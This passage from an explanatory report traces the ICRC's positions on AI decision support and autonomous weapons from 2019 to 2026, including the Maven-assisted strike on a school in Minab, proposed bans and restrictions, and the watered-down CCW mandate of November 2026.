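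The ICRC also described how several systems might work in sequence. One classifies possible targets in drone footage, a second recommends a weapon, and a third predicts how the enemy will respond. An error by the first system can affect everything that follows. If a force's targeting policy is unlawful, AI will repeat the harm faster and on a larger scale.

The 2024 report is more specific than the 2019 one about which tasks suit AI. The ICRC considered AI better suited to logistics, transport planning and choosing between available weapons, where the possible outcomes are finite and good test data are easier to get. It considered AI poorly suited to inferring people's intentions, such as whether a civilian's actions amount to taking part in the fighting. This judgment is a strong objection to the personalized targeting the ICRC had warned about in 2019. The ICRC also ruled out AI decision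 support in the command and control of nuclear weapons, which the 2019 report had only listed as a possible use.

The ICRC wrote that commanders must assess information from all reasonably available sources, and that one system's output is unlikely to be enough, especially for an attack planned in advance. It recommended "tactical patience", or pausing to learn more about a situation. Armed forces would probably have to slow parts of the decision-making process on purpose.

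The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, of 11 April 2025, turned these ideas into 16 preliminary recommendations. Users should be able to challenge an output and see how current the underlying data are. Developers should retest a system when its intended use changes or when it performs worse in war than expected. Armed forces should review how systems performed after operations and suspend those with serious problems until they are fixed.

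The submission partly fills the 2019 report's gap on legal review. States must review decision-support software if it is part of the process in which they expect to use a weapon, and must update the review whenever they significantly modify the software or use it in a new way. The ICRC asked States to consider similar reviews for all AI systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, "at a minimum as a matter of policy or good practice". This wording suggests the ICRC was not sure the law already requires such a broad review. By contrast, the submission calls for new binding rules on autonomous weapons.

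### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a severe test of these ideas. US forces used the Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir. According to Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Hudson, citing Reuters, wrote that it supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

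*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, an analysis for Newsweek (O'Connor, 2026), reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. The average gives an idea of how much there was to check, but it does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people can work at once and may have chosen some targets long before the war.

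On that first day, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 123 children, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

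According to press reports that cite US officials, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Outlook India reported that Palantir denies there is evidence its software was at fault. These accounts can both be true, because software that works as intended can still recommend a school as a target if its data are out of date.

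The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November 2026, so AI's role in the strike remains uncertain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. The public does not know what that person saw, how long they had, or whether the system showed the age of its data. An analyst working by hand from the same outdated imagery might have made the same mistake.

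If Petraeus is right, Maven was a decision-support system in this strike, not an autonomous weapon, so the limits the ICRC sought on autonomous weapons would not have applied. On the simplest reading, the strike would also have met the requirement in the 2019 report that AI should not replace human decision-makers. The warnings in the June paper about time and automation bias, and the later advice to check other sources, are more relevant. A school is a fixed target, and an attacker opening a planned campaign usually has time to check such a target again.

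### Can faster analysis spare civilians?

The 2019 report acknowledges that faster and broader analysis may help people comply with IHL and reduce the risks to civilians. For example, software could detect a playground in recent images, compare them with an old target file and warn the commander. In 2024, the ICRC suggested that armed forces develop tools to track civilian populations and recognize protective emblems. It said a possible obstacle was that armed forces were collecting more and more data to identify targets, but might not be investing as much in data about people and objects they must not attack.

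So far there is little evidence of these benefits in practice. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early US military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm. Harm increased when the United States introduced AI into its targeting there. AI may not have caused the increase, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them also affect how many civilians die. The early systems are also a poor guide to what current AI could do if armed forces used it mainly to protect civilians.

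Much depends on whether armed forces use the time that AI saves to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use current systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that after the Minab strike, the US command responsible for the Middle East tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. An AI check could catch an outdated target file that a tired analyst would miss. But if it draws on the same outdated data, its agreement adds little and may make the analyst more confident in a mistake.

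## Did States agree to the limits the report called for?

States had still not agreed to limits on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In November 2026 they agreed to work on an "instrument" over the next two years, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

### The conference and the guiding principles

The 33rd International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, in December 2019, passed no resolution on the limits the report called for, but the ICRC had submitted the report only for information. The conference's resolution on IHL, "Bringing IHL home", concerned how States put existing law into practice nationally. One of the five sessions on the conference's IHL day covered new technologies, including autonomous weapons and military AI, with the Challenges Report as its background document. According to *International humanitarian law*, the International Conference's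 web page about the day, the session was meant to make participants aware of the challenges and give them concepts for addressing them.

The CCW parties had gone a little further a month earlier, when they endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Government experts had agreed on ten in 2018 and added one in 2019. Several match the ICRC's position, including that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

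The principle added in 2019 comes closest to the ICRC's main concern. "Human-machine interaction" should ensure, under this principle, that any use of the weapons complies with international law. But this interaction may occur at various stages of a weapon's life, so a State could argue that careful design and testing are enough. The ICRC considered activation and operation the most important stages. The principles also set no limits on any weapon.

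In *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), its statement to the CCW meeting, the ICRC welcomed the new principle but insisted that States still needed to limit both the types of autonomous weapon and the situations in which armed forces use them. It asked whether autonomous weapons designed to use force against people were acceptable at all, and whether those designed to attack objects were acceptable where civilians were at risk. It told States that the limits could be policies, standards or new binding rules, and did not yet ask for a treaty.

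### 2021: the ICRC answers its own questions

In its May 2021 position, the ICRC answered the questions that the 2019 report had left open. It recommended that States adopt legally binding rules to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others.

| Question left open in 2019 | Rule proposed in 2021 |
|---|---|
| How predictable must the weapon be? | Ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |
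| What may it attack? | Ban weapons designed or used to target people; limit the others to certain objects, such as those that are military by nature |
| Where, and for how long? | Limit the area, duration and scale of use, and keep the weapons away from civilians and civilian objects |
| How much supervision does it need? | Require effective supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time |

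The ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons was the largest step. In 2019 the ICRC had written only that the principles of humanity "may demand" limits or prohibitions on some types of weapon.

The proposed rules contain no figures for hours or square kilometres, and negotiators would have much to argue about in words such as "sufficiently" and "effective". The rules would still settle some cases. The radar-hunting weapon in the earlier example would have acceptable targets, because it attacks only radars, which are military by nature. But the commander could not send it out unsupervised for six hours over an area that contains a clinic.

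In 2021 the ICRC said it had been urging States to agree on limits since 2015, but this is hard to reconcile with its much more modest requests in 2015.

### The call for a treaty

At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the ICRC and several campaign groups pushed for States to start work on a treaty, but States agreed only to continue discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). They had already been discussing the subject for eight years, according to Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (2022).

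The ICRC then sought support outside the CCW. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly appealed to States to negotiate a treaty of prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. The 2024 Challenges Report repeated the ICRC's recommendation of binding rules, whereas the 2019 report had called for limits without specifying their form.

The UN General Assembly also adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2025 resolution had the backing of 156 States, but Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, complained that it only encouraged "further exchanges". States that voted for it therefore did not necessarily support a treaty.

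### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC set out its legal reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025 that it reissued in March 2026. The paper first addresses when an autonomous weapon's "attack" starts. In the ICRC's view, each time the weapon selects and strikes something counts as a separate attack, but they all start when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that the weapon operates without them after activation. The ICRC cites the CCW's protocol on mines, under which several of the rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

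Commanders must therefore assess the lawfulness of every possible strike before they activate the weapon. They must consider anyone or anything that might trigger it anywhere in the area while it is active, and allow for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances". The commander with the radar-hunting weapon would have to consider at launch whether a crew might park a radar beside a clinic, the air raid might end, or friendly troops might capture a radar. Nobody could do this reliably for 400 square kilometres of inhabited country over six hours, though it might be possible for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea. This is why the ICRC argues that commanders can fulfil the duty only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

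This reasoning brings the ICRC closer to the United States in one respect, because both now expect the commander to make the main legal judgement when activating the weapon. In 2019 the ICRC had stressed judgement close in time to the attack. The two still apply different tests, as the United States asks whether the overall risk to civilians from activating the weapon is excessive, while the ICRC wants the commander to ensure that each possible strike would be lawful.

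The ICRC's test is too strict if taken literally, because no commander can guarantee the outcome of events nobody could have foreseen. The words "reasonably foreseeable" make it workable, but lawyers would still disagree about what a particular commander should have foreseen.

The paper also gives legal reasons for the two bans. A person's status can change in seconds, for example when a soldier surrenders or is wounded, and a target profile written in advance can hardly cover every way people move and behave in war. The ICRC considers it "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile attacks on people by autonomous weapons with the rule of distinction. It has similar doubts about objects that become military only through their use, such as a house from which soldiers are firing. A warship or a military radar is more likely to remain a lawful target between the weapon's activation and its strike.

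On predictability, the ICRC argues that a weapon is probably indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful, if machine learning can change how it works after activation. It has the same concern about complex swarms, whose behaviour users can predict only in terms of probabilities. Relying on probabilities is not a strong objection by itself, because artillery crews also know only roughly where a shell will land. The strength of the objection depends on how wide the range of possible outcomes is and whether the user knows that range.

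#### Present military practice

According to the ICRC, armed forces already observe many of the limits it wants. They typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC counts them as simple autonomous weapons, and armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions, which has been disastrous for civilians.

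This makes the proposed restrictions look easy to accept, but it also lets opponents of a treaty argue that armed forces may not need new law if they are already careful under existing law. The ICRC answers that the practice is changing. It cites the rapid introduction of AI into targeting, the development of swarms, and "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions, which armed forces may use against more types of target and in more situations.

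By August 2026, the ICRC was describing the weapons as "spreading fast" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). That November, campaigners were more cautious, saying that drones able to strike on their own had been used in a few places but not widely, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

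### Why States disagreed about binding rules

The United States argued in 2019 that existing law was enough, and in 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty. In a 2019 paper for the CCW experts, Russia also argued that States could address the concerns by applying existing law faithfully, and that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. If these claims are right, a treaty would add little protection and might keep useful weapons out of service.

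Military advantage also discourages agreement. The United States, Russia and other States that already possess such weapons technology hesitate to accept constraints on it, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Fear of attack has also made some governments less willing to give up weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) noted that European countries had recently withdrawn from the landmine ban treaty because of threats from Russia.

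The majority wanted a treaty partly because States disagree about how much human control existing law requires. Seventy States had told the General Assembly in October 2022 that people must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" when using weapons. A treaty could define what is appropriate and give developers and commanders clearer instructions. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, also warned that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

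The ICRC likewise argued that rules work best when States adopt them early, as they did with a 1995 CCW protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before armed forces had widely used them. But autonomous weapons are a much broader class of weapon. Few armed forces depended on blinding lasers, whereas some autonomous weapons already defend ships and vehicles.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

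In 2023 the CCW parties asked government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the words of a United Nations (2025) meeting report. The experts' chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, developed a "rolling text" that he revised from session to session. It included a requirement for "context appropriate human judgment and control", similar to the "context-specific" judgements of the 2019 Challenges Report.

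Support for negotiating on the basis of the text grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to do so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 States that had said the same by August 2026, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the experts' progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

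The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on new rules. By the middle of the week, 98 States supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the proposal became weaker with almost every draft. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the sequence:

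1. Supporters first proposed to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, with further rules only "where appropriate".
3. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
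4. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

States adopted the mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia had reportedly objected to both expressions dropped in the last step, and its head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Løvold, who reported this, belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts support the main points. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to "negotiate". The United States was among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo summary in intlawch's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

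The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The ICRC (2026) treated the outcome as a failure to launch negotiations and renewed its call for binding rules. The mandate does not rule out a binding protocol, but any single party can block one.

Thöni told AFP that the process should work out which weapons IHL forbids and which lawful weapons States can regulate. This resembles the ICRC's 2021 division between weapons to ban and weapons to restrict. However, identifying what IHL already forbids is a narrower task than adopting new bans. It might be enough to rule out unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC already considers unlawful. It is less likely to produce a complete ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, because that proposal rests partly on ethics.

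Løvold concluded that States wanting to protect people from these weapons will have to do so outside the CCW. States did this with the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. Neither Russia nor the United States could block a new treaty negotiated outside the CCW, but it would not bind them unless they joined.
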